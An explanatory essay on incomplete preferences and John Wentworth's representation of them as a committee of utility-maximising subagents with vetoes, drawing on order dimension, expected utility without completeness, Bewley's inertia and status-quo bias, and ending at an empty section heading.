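# Subagents, incomplete preferences, and whether contracts can remove them

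## What does it mean for preferences to be incomplete?

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a household, a firm or a computer program. Its preferences are incomplete when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. The standard theory of rational choice rules this out. It describes a rational agent as one that maximises a single utility function, and no utility function can represent such preferences.

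In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be described as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto over what the agent does. In 2023 he and David Lorell, following Nate Soares, argued that the subagents would gain by making contracts with each other, until the agent as a whole maximised a single utility function. If they are right, agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make those preferences complete.

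### Preference, indifference and gaps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines the other preference relations in the usual way from one basic relation, "ranks at least as high as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y but not Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent between them when it ranks each at least as high as the other, and it has a preferential gap between them when it ranks neither at least as high as the other.

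An agent's preferences are complete if, for any options X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X, or both. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z.

Suppose two friends, John and David, share a pizza and must agree on one topping. These numbers record how much each likes the options:

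| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

We can treat the pair as one agent that prefers one topping to another only when at least one friend likes it more and neither likes it less. The pair prefers sausage to every other topping, and every other topping to cheese. It also prefers pepperoni to mushroom, since both friends do. David likes anchovy more than pepperoni or mushroom, but John likes it less than either, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of those two toppings.

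### What a utility function represents

A utility function assigns a number to each option. When the agent knows exactly what each option will give it, the function represents the agent's preferences if X's number is at least as high as Y's exactly when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so John's five numbers could be 0, 20, 21, 1 and 500 and still describe the same ranking.

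A utility function can exist only where preferences are complete, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Giving two options the same number can't fill a gap in preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility in the pizza example, anchovy would have the same number as mushroom and the same number as pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have the same number as each other. But the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, which requires pepperoni to have the higher number, so no assignment of numbers works.

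Most choices involve risk, and the theory handles it with lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent maximises expected utility when it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The spacing of the utilities now matters as well as their order. A coin toss between anchovy and pepperoni is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 to John, so he is indifferent between the toss and a certain mushroom pizza, which is also worth 2. If mushroom were worth 2.9 to him, he would still rank the five pizzas in the same order, but he would prefer the mushroom pizza to the toss.

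The theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944. Preferences over lotteries have a utility function of this kind if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its rankings chain together.
- Independence: if it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, it also prefers a 30% chance of pepperoni to a 30% chance of mushroom, provided that the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
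- Continuity: if it prefers sausage to mushroom and mushroom to cheese, then a gamble between sausage and cheese beats mushroom when the chance of sausage is high enough, and loses to mushroom when that chance is low enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether idealising preferences as complete was appropriate (quoted in Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), *Consequences of comparability*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out how much of the theory holds without this assumption. A good deal does, but while X still has a higher number than Y if the agent prefers X to Y, a higher number no longer implies a preference.

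Adding up the friends' numbers gives an example. Cheese gets 0, mushroom 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8, which respects every preference the pair has. Yet it also puts anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, and the pair has no such view. John's numbers alone would respect the pair's preferences just as well with anchovy below mushroom, and so would David's with anchovy above pepperoni. Each of these rankings is a completion, a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills its gaps. Nothing in the pair's preferences picks out one completion over the others. (Aumann (1964) had to correct the original paper, one of whose theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, and John and David need only two.)

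### The small-improvement test

In the pizza example, the preferences have gaps because the rule for the pair creates them. With a real person, it is unclear how anyone could tell a gap from indifference, since in both cases the person may shrug and pick at random.

The usual test comes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1974). Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies it to a person comparing two careers, one as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary rises by a dollar, she prefers the improved legal career to the original one, since it is the same job with more money. But she surely doesn't now prefer it to philosophy, because a dollar is too little to settle that choice. This means she didn't consider the two original careers equally good. If she had, she would have preferred the legal career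 with the extra dollar to philosophy, since anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes the agent prefer it, whereas a gap persists through at least some improvements. Gustafsson includes this difference in his definition of a gap because, he argues, the distinction would have no practical content without it. The pizza example also meets this condition. Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they still don't prefer pepperoni to anchovy.

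Chang also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Law becomes the worse career if the lawyer's salary is cut enough, and the better one if it is raised enough. If a one-dollar raise can never take law from worse to better, then at some salary in between, law is neither. The careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. Chang admits that this looks uncomfortably like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. She argues that the resemblance is superficial, but one of the main objections to gaps relies on it.

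### Gaps and ignorance

A person stuck between law and philosophy may have complete preferences but not know which career she prefers. The dollar test cannot rule this out by itself, because someone who suspects that one career is much better, but cannot tell which, will still be stuck after a dollar is added to either one.

Chang answers with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what the hidden ranking would be a fact about. Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before the tea arrived, so Chang switched the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

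That settles little about careers, where nobody has this sort of authority. For such cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two candidates have written, taken outside opinions and discussed them at length, and concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. She says the members have positive evidence for that conclusion, and that anyone who thinks they are mistaken must explain why careful judges make the same mistake so regularly. This reply is weaker than the one about coffee, because thorough research can still miss a real difference, but it does shift some of the burden of proof to those who think the judges are wrong.

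A pair of options that the agent has never thought about need not be a gap either. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare the options, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the sum. On this account, a gap exists only where comparing the options would not produce a ranking. John and David's gaps are of this kind, because anchovy still has no place in the ranking even when all ten numbers are known.

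### Does rationality permit gaps?

Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose as well as a description of how they do. Some choices are so hypothetical that the person will never face them, and others are too complex for an honest answer. He imagines someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery to cocoa when those chances are reversed, but who will not name the exact odds at which the preference flips. This person does not seem to be making a mistake.

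The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought the problem lies in the options rather than in the chooser's limits. If neither option is better, and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other, Raz took this as the mark of incommensurability. He held that there is then no true comparison between them, even for someone who knew everything. Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. Her example starts with Mozart and a very bad sculptor, who is plainly less creative. If the sculptor improves in one respect at a time, by tiny steps, until he is Michelangelo, no single step seems to make the two artists incomparable. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, in a fourth way that she calls being "on a par". Parity still doesn't satisfy the completeness condition, which allows only preference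 and indifference.

John Broome accepts the hard cases and explains them as vagueness. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, a chapter in a 2022 volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares "better than" with "redder than". In a row of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, the first are definitely redder than a reddish orange, the last are definitely not, and those in the middle are unsettled. One can treat a vague word as a set of precise meanings, or sharpenings, and count a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them. On Broome's view, each sharpening of "better" gives a complete ranking. A choice is hard when the sharpenings disagree, and a dollar doesn't settle it because a dollar is too little to make them all agree.

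Broome's main formal argument is that hard cases come in degrees. Going up the row, each colour compares a little more favourably with the orange, which makes sense if each is redder on more and more sharpenings. It makes less sense if every colour in the middle zone is definitely not redder, definitely not less red and definitely not equally red. Broome does not call this conclusive. He also no longer treats an earlier argument as a general proof, because Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle behind it. The vagueness view does not depend on that principle. Elson (2017) defends the view without it in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, and Gustafsson (2013) holds that the small-improvement argument fails simply because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

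This is less of a problem for someone who believes in gaps than it seems. Broome writes about which things are better, and Dorr and colleagues cite him as seeming to allow a rational person's preferences to be incomplete. Also, "better on every sharpening" works almost exactly like the rule that John and David follow, with each friend's ranking as one sharpening. They still have to order something to eat, whether the anchovy case is called a gap or an indeterminacy.

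Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl hold the strongest view, that even irrational people have no gaps in their preferences. Their evidence is the way we talk. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. In *The case for comparability* (2022), they point out that this inference sounds valid for any comparative, and that it would be invalid if one paper could be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as another. Their 2021 paper argues that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and notes that the natural way to say this in Finnish is literally "I like tea more than coffee". So if "likes more" never leaves a gap, "prefers" doesn't either, and people who think they have a gap are confusing the lack of any known preference with the lack of any preference.

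Most philosophers who have considered the matter disagree, as the three acknowledge. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) have replied to a further set of arguments by Dorr and colleagues, which start from the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good. Dorr and colleagues allow that one may define a new relation that leaves some pairs unranked. They also concede that anyone who equates preference with a disposition to choose will want to reject completeness, because an agent can be disposed to take a better-paid legal career over a worse-paid one and yet have no settled disposition between either of them and philosophy. They doubt that "prefer" ever means this. But what an agent with gaps would do depends on its dispositions, so even if they are right about the English word, that doesn't settle how John and David rank anchovy.

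According to the coherence argument, an agent that does not maximise a utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan whose result the agent ranks below the result of another plan available to it. This is the argument for completeness that bears most directly on how agents act. Critics dispute its claim most where it concerns completeness.

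## How can incomplete preferences be represented by a committee?

In his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth starts by accepting one part of the coherence argument, that an agent with circular preferences wastes resources. It will pay to swap cheese for pepperoni, pepperoni for mushroom and mushroom for cheese, and end up where it started with less money. An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid this. If it refuses to trade between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, nobody can take it through the whole cycle. Yet no utility function over pizzas describes such an agent. Wentworth proposed using several utility functions instead, one for each member of an imagined committee.

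### From a graph to a committee

His example has four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to none and both toppings to one, but it has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom.

A graph of these preferences has a dot for each pizza and arrows that run from worse to better. The agent prefers B to A exactly when the arrows lead from A to B. Here they lead from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. They don't lead from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, and they never form a loop. Wentworth calls preferences consistent when their graph has no loops.

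Without loops, the options can always be listed so that every arrow points forward, for example cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Wentworth calls an option's position in the list its "weak utility". Like Aumann's functions, it preserves every preference the agent has but also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Each list is one completion, and swapping pepperoni and mushroom gives another that works equally well.

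Wentworth's objection to weak utility is that it treats the gap as a hidden preference that nobody has discovered yet. To describe an agent that really has no preference, he keeps more than one ranking. Suppose one committee member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
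| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If each column is an axis, the four pizzas are the corners of a square. Under John and David's rule, the pizza with both toppings beats the other three, and cheese loses to the other three. Pepperoni is higher on one axis and mushroom on the other, so neither beats the other. These are the preferences in the graph.

Wentworth's wording requires the better option to be "higher along all dimensions", which is slightly too strict for these numbers because pepperoni and cheese tie on the mushroom axis. Using each pizza's positions in the two lists as its coordinates removes the ties. Counting from zero, cheese is at (0,0), pepperoni at (1,2), mushroom at (2,1) and the pizza with both at (3,3), so a better pizza is higher on both axes.

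John and David's numbers already have this form, with mushroom at (2,1), pepperoni at (3,2) and anchovy at (1,3).

### How many subagents are needed

Mathematicians knew long before Wentworth that any finite set of options with consistent preferences can be placed in a space like this. *Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941) defines the dimension of an ordering as the smallest number of complete rankings such that X is above Y in the ordering exactly when X is above Y in every ranking. In Wentworth's terms, the dimension is the smallest number of subagents that can represent the agent.

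Dushnik and Miller prove that such rankings exist using a 1930 result of Edward Szpilrajn's. If an agent has a gap between two options, one completion of its preferences ranks the first option above the second, and another ranks the second above the first. Taking both completions for every gap gives a set of rankings that all respect the agent's preferences. For each gap, at least two of these rankings disagree, so they are unanimous exactly where the agent has a preference. Two rankings per gap are therefore always enough. John and David's toppings have two gaps, which would give four rankings, but the two friends' own rankings are enough. The dimension is two, because a single ranking has no gaps and so could not represent these preferences.

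Some preferences need many subagents, as in this pizza version of an example from Dushnik and Miller. Suppose the menu offers each topping on its own and every pizza that leaves out exactly one topping. The agent prefers one pizza to another only if the first has all the second's toppings and more. With mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy as the toppings, the menu has six pizzas. The agent has a gap between mushroom alone and the pizza with pepperoni and anchovy, so some subagent must rank mushroom alone higher. Likewise, some subagent must rank pepperoni alone above the pizza with mushroom and anchovy.

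One subagent cannot rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-anchovy and also rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-anchovy. It prefers either pizza with anchovy to the same pizza without, because there is more on it, so it would have to rank mushroom above itself. Each topping therefore needs its own subagent. Twenty toppings need twenty subagents, although this menu has only forty pizzas.

Mathematicians call this pattern the standard example, and no ordering of four or more options needs more subagents for its size. Toshio Hiraguchi proved that such an ordering needs at most half as many subagents as it has options, rounded down (*Tree-width and dimension*, 2013). Kenneth Bogart and William Trotter showed that, with eight or more options, only the standard examples need exactly half (*Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets*, 2013).

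The number of subagents needed is also at most the size of the largest group of options in which every pair is a gap. *Comparing Dushnik-Miller Dimension, Boolean Dimension and Local Dimension* (2017) reports that Robert Dilworth noted this limit in a footnote in 1950. The limit can be far higher than the number needed. If John and David divide a hundred sweets and each cares only about his own share, there are 101 possible divisions, with a gap between any two of them. Dilworth's limit is then 101 subagents, but two are enough, one for John and one for David.

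Standard examples are not the only source of large committees. Hodor, Micek and Trotter (2026), in *On dimension of posets excluding a standard example*, study orderings that contain no copy of the six-pizza pattern. They prove that the largest dimension of such an ordering with n options grows no faster than n^(2/3) log n, and they construct a family in which it grows at least as fast as n^(1/3)/log n. (They credit the proofs to OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra.)

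So a committee is a more useful description of some preferences than of others. If the menu offered every combination of twenty toppings, it would have more than a million pizzas, but one subagent per topping would still represent an agent that simply wants more toppings. A committee half as large as the menu, however, is hardly simpler than a list of the preferences. Wentworth's argument shows that a committee exists whenever there are finitely many options, but it gives no reason to expect a small one. He notes that with infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

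### Committees that rank lotteries

*Why Subagents?* deals only with options without risk. Wentworth conjectured that a similar result would hold under uncertainty for any agent that nobody can exploit, and called this "a wide-open problem". Economists had already solved a related problem, but they assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, except completeness, rather than deriving them from the agent's resistance to exploitation.

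The main result is by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They prove that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet the remaining conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Eₚ[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here p ≽ q means that the agent ranks p at least as high as q, and Eₚ[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. The theorem requires the set of possible prizes to be a compact metric space, a condition that any finite set meets. If the preferences are complete, a single utility function is enough, as in the standard theory.

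Suppose John and David can have either an anchovy pizza or a lottery that gives them sausage with probability x and cheese otherwise. The lottery is worth 4x to each of them, while anchovy is worth 1 to John and 3 to David. If x is 75% or more, the lottery is worth at least 3 to both, so the pair prefers it. If x is 25% or less, it is worth at most 1 to both, so the pair prefers anchovy. Between those probabilities, John wants the lottery and David wants anchovy, so the pair has a gap, much like Aumann's cocoa drinker. An agent with complete preferences would instead be indifferent at a single probability.

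Dubra and colleagues describe the set of utility functions as "unique in a well defined sense", but the same preferences can be represented in more than one way. Adding a constant to John's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of his rankings. The committee can also include redundant members. Suppose Mary joins, and her utility for each pizza is the sum of John's and David's. If both friends expect at least as much utility from one lottery as from another, so does Mary, so giving her a veto makes no difference. The same is true of anyone whose utilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights.

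On a finite menu, the only other possible variation is to use functions that such sums approach but never reach. Any finite committee with the pair's preferences over lotteries must therefore include someone with John's utilities and someone with David's, up to a change of scale and zero point. But some agents' preferences can't be represented by a finite committee. With four or more outcomes, the set of utility functions can form a cone with a round cross-section, which no finite number of functions can generate.

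### What the agent does when subagents disagree

A set of utility functions determines which options the agent ranks, but not what the agent does when choosing between options it doesn't rank. Wentworth adds a veto rule for these cases, under which the committee accepts a change only if no subagent objects. He interprets "no preference" as a preference for keeping what the agent already has.

Under this rule, gaps and indifference lead to different behaviour. If John and David each find two pizzas equally good, they may swap back and forth between them for free. If they disagree about which pizza is better, they refuse to swap in either direction.

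The friends could keep the same utility functions but use another rule, such as tossing a coin whenever they disagreed, or letting John choose on weekdays and David at weekends. They would then end up eating different pizzas than under the veto rule. The veto rule also works only if the friends already have a pizza they can keep. If they have not ordered yet and the restaurant has only pepperoni and anchovy, the rule doesn't determine which to order.

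Economists have studied similar rules. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, a 2018 survey, describes a model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok in which the agent chooses a designated status quo whenever it cannot compare the options. Bewley (2002) gives the fullest defence of such a rule in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986.

Bewley writes about people who do not know the probabilities they face. His agent needs a set of probability distributions, whereas John and David need two utility functions. The agent prefers one gamble to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out that gaps in preferences can thus come from beliefs, tastes, or both.

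Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. If we treat dollars as utility, she prefers buying the ticket to doing nothing if it costs less than 30 cents, and prefers selling one if she can get more than 60 cents. At 45 cents, she has no preference between trading and not trading. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she then does nothing, because she accepts a new option only if she prefers it to the status quo.

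He says explicitly that inertia does not follow from having incomplete preferences or from being rational: "Inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality." Someone choosing a plan for her whole life could just as rationally choose one that has a gap with the status quo. Two people with the same preferences may also choose different plans. If inertia holds, neither will then switch to the other's plan merely because it is no worse.

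Under Bewley's strict version of inertia, a person faced with a completely unexpected option abandons her existing plan only if the new plan beats it under every probability distribution she considers. For options she foresees, Bewley proves that she can find a plan that satisfies inertia and that no other plan beats, provided the new options are suitably independent of the rest of her life. Without some such condition, there may be no such plan.

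Bewley also considers people who haven't thought ahead, and whom inertia can leave worse off. His example is someone who borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, and thinks the chance of the lower income is between a sixth and a third. If she ignores the possibility that someone may offer her insurance, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When the offer comes, buying insurance does not improve her position under every probability in that range, so she declines out of inertia. But she could have borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy insurance if she got the chance. That plan is better under every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was. He therefore defends this looser kind of inertia as a sensible habit for people who cannot plan for everything.

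He also argues for inertia on the grounds that without it, an agent's choices between unranked options would be arbitrary, and that most of the theory's testable predictions come from it. Inertia also blocks money pumps, since an agent that moves only to options it prefers cannot return to where it started. This supports Wentworth's claim that a committee with vetoes need not waste resources by going in circles, but it does not show that every agent with incomplete preferences uses vetoes. The veto rule can also make a committee miss gains that its members could share, which is the starting point of Wentworth and Lorell's later post, *Why Not Subagents?*

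### Do the subagents exist?

Wentworth suggested that his construction offers "a theoretical basis" for the idea that a human mind contains many subagents with competing wants, which negotiate over what the person does. He hypothesised that human behaviour in most situations approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers.

One difficulty is that different committees can represent the same preferences. Suppose an agent has gaps between all three of pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. One member could rank them in that order and another in reverse. Alternatively, one member could rank mushroom first, pepperoni second and anchovy last, and another the reverse of that. Any two members with opposite rankings of the three would fit, so the agent's choices between pizzas don't reveal which members it "really" has.

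Its choices between lotteries could narrow this down. Suppose each member assigns a utility of 2 to its favourite topping, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last, and the choice is between mushroom and a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy. If both members rank mushroom in the middle, mushroom and the toss are each worth 1 to both of them, so the committee is indifferent. If one member ranks mushroom first and the other ranks it last, the first prefers mushroom and the second prefers the toss, so there is a gap.

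Even a unique set of utility functions would not show that the agent has parts. A vending machine could store a table of every swap that John and David would both accept. It would make the same choices as the two friends, but nothing inside it would prefer anchovy to pepperoni. Critics of Wentworth's post similarly objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences might also be incomplete because it lacks information or computing power, and neither requires a second agent inside it.

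In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader doubted the veto and suggested that a majority of subagents might decide which thoughts reach consciousness. Another replied that the unanimity need not be literal, as long as some parts of the mind are strong enough to block a decision on a given question.

The choice of voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose three subagents rank the toppings as follows:

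- mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy
- pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom
- anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni

By majority vote, mushroom beats pepperoni, pepperoni beats anchovy, and anchovy beats mushroom, a kind of loop that Wentworth's construction excludes. A unanimous committee can't produce such a loop, because going round it would leave some member better off with the same pizza it started with. When *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) drops transitivity and continuity as well as completeness, it represents preferences with coalitions of utility functions instead of a single unanimous committee. Wentworth has agreed that his model depends mostly on how the subagents interact.

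Wentworth also gave a reason to expect real subagents. If evolution starts with an architecture made of subagents, it can try many variations without producing an agent whose preferences form loops. He conjectured that most small changes to other architectures would produce such loops, so behaviour like a committee's would rarely evolve without an actual committee. This is a claim about how minds develop, and the mathematics of order dimension gives it no support. He imagined testing his hypothesis by examining a complete scan of a human brain to see whether it contained one optimiser or several.

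A more modest defence is that the committee is only a description of the agent. Economists say that someone maximises a utility function without supposing that she has a number stored in her head, and a set of utility functions with vetoes can describe an agent with gaps in her preferences in the same way. On this reading, Wentworth's construction is sound, and the vending machine is no objection to it.

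But an agent that merely behaves like a committee won't necessarily do everything a real committee would do. The two columns in a vending machine's description can't talk to each other, make an offer or sign an agreement, as John and David can. So any argument that subagents will make contracts needs a further reason to think that the agent has parts that can bargain, or some other process with the same effect.

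## Why do incomplete preferences and subagents arise?

Whether an agent has parts that can bargain depends on why its preferences have gaps. John and David together have gaps because they are two people. A single person may have gaps because her choices depend on her past, because she has no exact rate for trading one value against another, or because different processes in her brain compete for control.

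### Preferences that depend on the past

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. If we treat the options as just the two cities, the traveller's preferences form a loop.

The loop disappears once the description of each option includes where she came from, which gives four states instead of two. New York beats Boston for someone who came from Washington, and Boston beats New York for someone who came from Philadelphia. No arrow joins the first pair of states to the second, because a traveller who came from Washington cannot switch to having come from Philadelphia. Wentworth calls the extra information "hidden state", since an observer who sees only the city cannot tell the two New Yorks apart. The same method works for any preferences that depend on the past.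 If an agent's later preferences depend on how it reached a state, we can split that state in two, and repeat this until no such state remains.

Two subagents are enough to represent the traveller. Both rank the cities as she does for a given starting point, but one would always rather have come from Washington and the other from Philadelphia. They disagree only about her past, which they can't choose.

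Wentworth says the traveller "does not, and cannot" have a preference between the two New Yorks. That is doubtful on Gustafsson's account of preference, because the traveller might well prefer one if she compared them, for example because the trip from Philadelphia is less tiring. A single utility function would also describe everything she does. It could assign 1 to New York after Washington and to Boston after Philadelphia, and 0 to the other two states. This function ranks some states that she never chooses between, so none of her choices can contradict those rankings. We therefore need a committee to explain path dependence only when the agent could move between two hidden states and refuses to go in either direction.

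Wentworth still expects path dependence to be common. Evolution and market competition tend to eliminate agents that waste resources, but an agent's choices can depend on its history without wasting any.

### Several people with their own property

Wentworth's interest in the subject began with financial markets. They are the standard example of something that is hard to exploit, so a coherence argument suggests that a market should maximise a utility function, and he wanted to know which one. Economists hold that in general no such function exists. In their terms, the market has no representative agent, which would be a single imaginary trader whose choices matched the whole market's.

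The hidden state here is the distribution of wealth. Suppose, at today's prices, John likes to keep three quarters of his money in shares and David one quarter, with the rest in bonds. If John has $80 and David has $20, together they want $65 of shares. If David has the $80 and John the $20, they want only $35. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so to an observer who looked only at those, the same market would appear to demand two different portfolios. Which one it demands depends on who did better in earlier trading.

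The traders will also never vote to redistribute their own wealth, because each would veto a transfer to the other. Unlike the traveller, who cannot change her past, John could give David $30 today. He chooses not to, so this gap shows up in the traders' behaviour as well as in how one describes them.

Traders can avoid some vetoes by making side payments. An outside offer may leave John worse off if he bears the whole loss, but David can agree to share the gain with him. Wentworth's market accepts an outside trade if at least one way of dividing the results leaves no trader worse off.

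The veto rule also suits spouses who must agree on a house and partners who must all sign a lease. It suits a parliament less well, because a majority can take a minority's property. In all these cases, the subagents are people who can talk to each other, and Nate Soares's objection starts from this point. Wentworth recounts in *Why Not Subagents?* that his own earlier model let traders swap goods but left out the contracts they could make.

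### Values without an exact exchange rate

Someone with no hidden past and nobody to consult can still have gaps if she cares about more than one thing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates this with an agent who values love and money. She gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and money gets the remainder:

score = w × love + (1 − w) × money, for every w from 0.4 to 0.6

She prefers one life to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose she must choose between staying near her family and taking a job abroad, at various salaries:

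| Life | Love | Money | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Job abroad | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Job abroad, small raise | 4 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Job abroad, large raise | 4 | 11 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

The job abroad is better than staying at one end of the range and worse at the other, so she has a gap between them. The small raise improves the job but doesn't close the gap, as in Chang's case of the lawyer and the philosopher. The large raise is enough to close it.

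Each life's score changes in a straight line as w changes, so a life that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. Two subagents, one with each of the extreme weights, can therefore represent her. Both want love and money, and they differ only over the rate of exchange. At a weight of 0.4, a point of love is worth two thirds of a point of money, and at 0.6 it is worth one and a half. Under the veto rule, she will give up at most two thirds of a point of money to gain a point of love, but won't give up a point of love for less than one and a half points of money.

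A narrower range of weights leaves fewer gaps, so two parties can disagree about the exact weight and still rank every option on the menu. John and David's veto rule amounts to letting David's weight be anything from 0 to 1. If their utilities can be compared, and they agree that his weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, no gaps remain among the five pizzas. At 0.4, pepperoni scores 2.6, anchovy 1.8 and mushroom 1.6. At 0.6, the scores are 2.4, 2.2 and 1.4, so the order is the same. Some gambles between pizzas would still fall into a gap.

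Of all the explanations of gaps, this one assumes the least about what is inside the agent. But it gives the gap sharp edges, and a person who cannot say exactly how much money a point of love is worth probably cannot say exactly where her range of weights begins and ends either. Broome would say that those edges are vague too. The model also gives no reason to think that any part of her holds the weight 0.4, let alone that this part could negotiate with another that holds 0.6.

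### Parts of a mind

Some accounts of human motivation claim that the mind really is made up of parts. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes it as many simple processes, none of which can think by itself. In his account, if a child's impulse to build a tower of blocks stays in conflict with her impulse to knock it down, her urge to play with blocks weakens and she does something else. Under the veto rule, the deadlock would preserve the status quo, so she would stay in front of the half-built tower.

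The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time. In his model, a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. A reward of size A after a delay of D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose a person's k is 1, with delays in months. To her, $20 in two months is worth 6.7 now and $30 in three months is worth 7.5, so she plans to wait for the $30. Two months later, the $20 is available immediately and worth 20, while the $30 is still a month away and worth 15, so she takes the $20.

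Ainslie treats the earlier and later selves as parties with different interests who bargain. But this person's ranking is complete on both dates and changes in between. She can also lose money by paying to swap the $20 for the $30 and later paying to swap back, which a committee with fixed members and vetoes would never do.

In a series of posts begun in 2019, Kaj Sotala draws on neuroscience and psychotherapy to describe subagents that compete to control a person's attention and behavior. Their influence varies. Fear, for example, may strengthen some of them enough to overturn what the others had decided. Two subagents may also be just two habits that the same learning system has acquired.

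Accounts like these hold that a mind has working parts, that power shifts between the parts, and in some versions that the parts have different beliefs. None of this follows from a gap in preferences, as the love-and-money model shows, and Ainslie's example has conflict without any gap. If such accounts are right, the mind contains the bargaining parties that the love-and-money model lacks, but those parts don't have the fixed vetoes that guarantee Wentworth's committee won't choose in circles.

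### Keeping what one has

People often behave as the veto rule predicts. In an experiment Jack Knetsch published in 1989, students given a mug could swap it for a chocolate bar, and students given the chocolate could swap it for a mug. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Economists call this tendency status-quo bias, and some have used incomplete preferences to explain it.

Other explanations fit equally well. A loss-averse student minds giving up a mug more than she would enjoy gaining one, and her preferences may be complete once they take into account what she owns. Swapping also takes a little effort, which may be more than the swap is worth to her. Or she may keep the mug out of habit, without comparing the two items.

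The small-improvement test doesn't distinguish these explanations from a preference gap. A loss-averse mug owner who turns down the chocolate will probably also turn down the chocolate plus ten cents. She is much like Wentworth's traveller, because her preference between mug and chocolate depends on what she started with. A single utility function could describe her too, if its options were "a mug, having started with a mug" and so on.

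A better test is to have the person choose between two options she doesn't yet own. Loss aversion and the cost of swapping should then make no difference, but a gap in her preferences would remain. A lack of status-quo bias would not show that her preferences are complete either, since, as Bewley stressed, people can have gaps without inertia.

### Experiments on gaps

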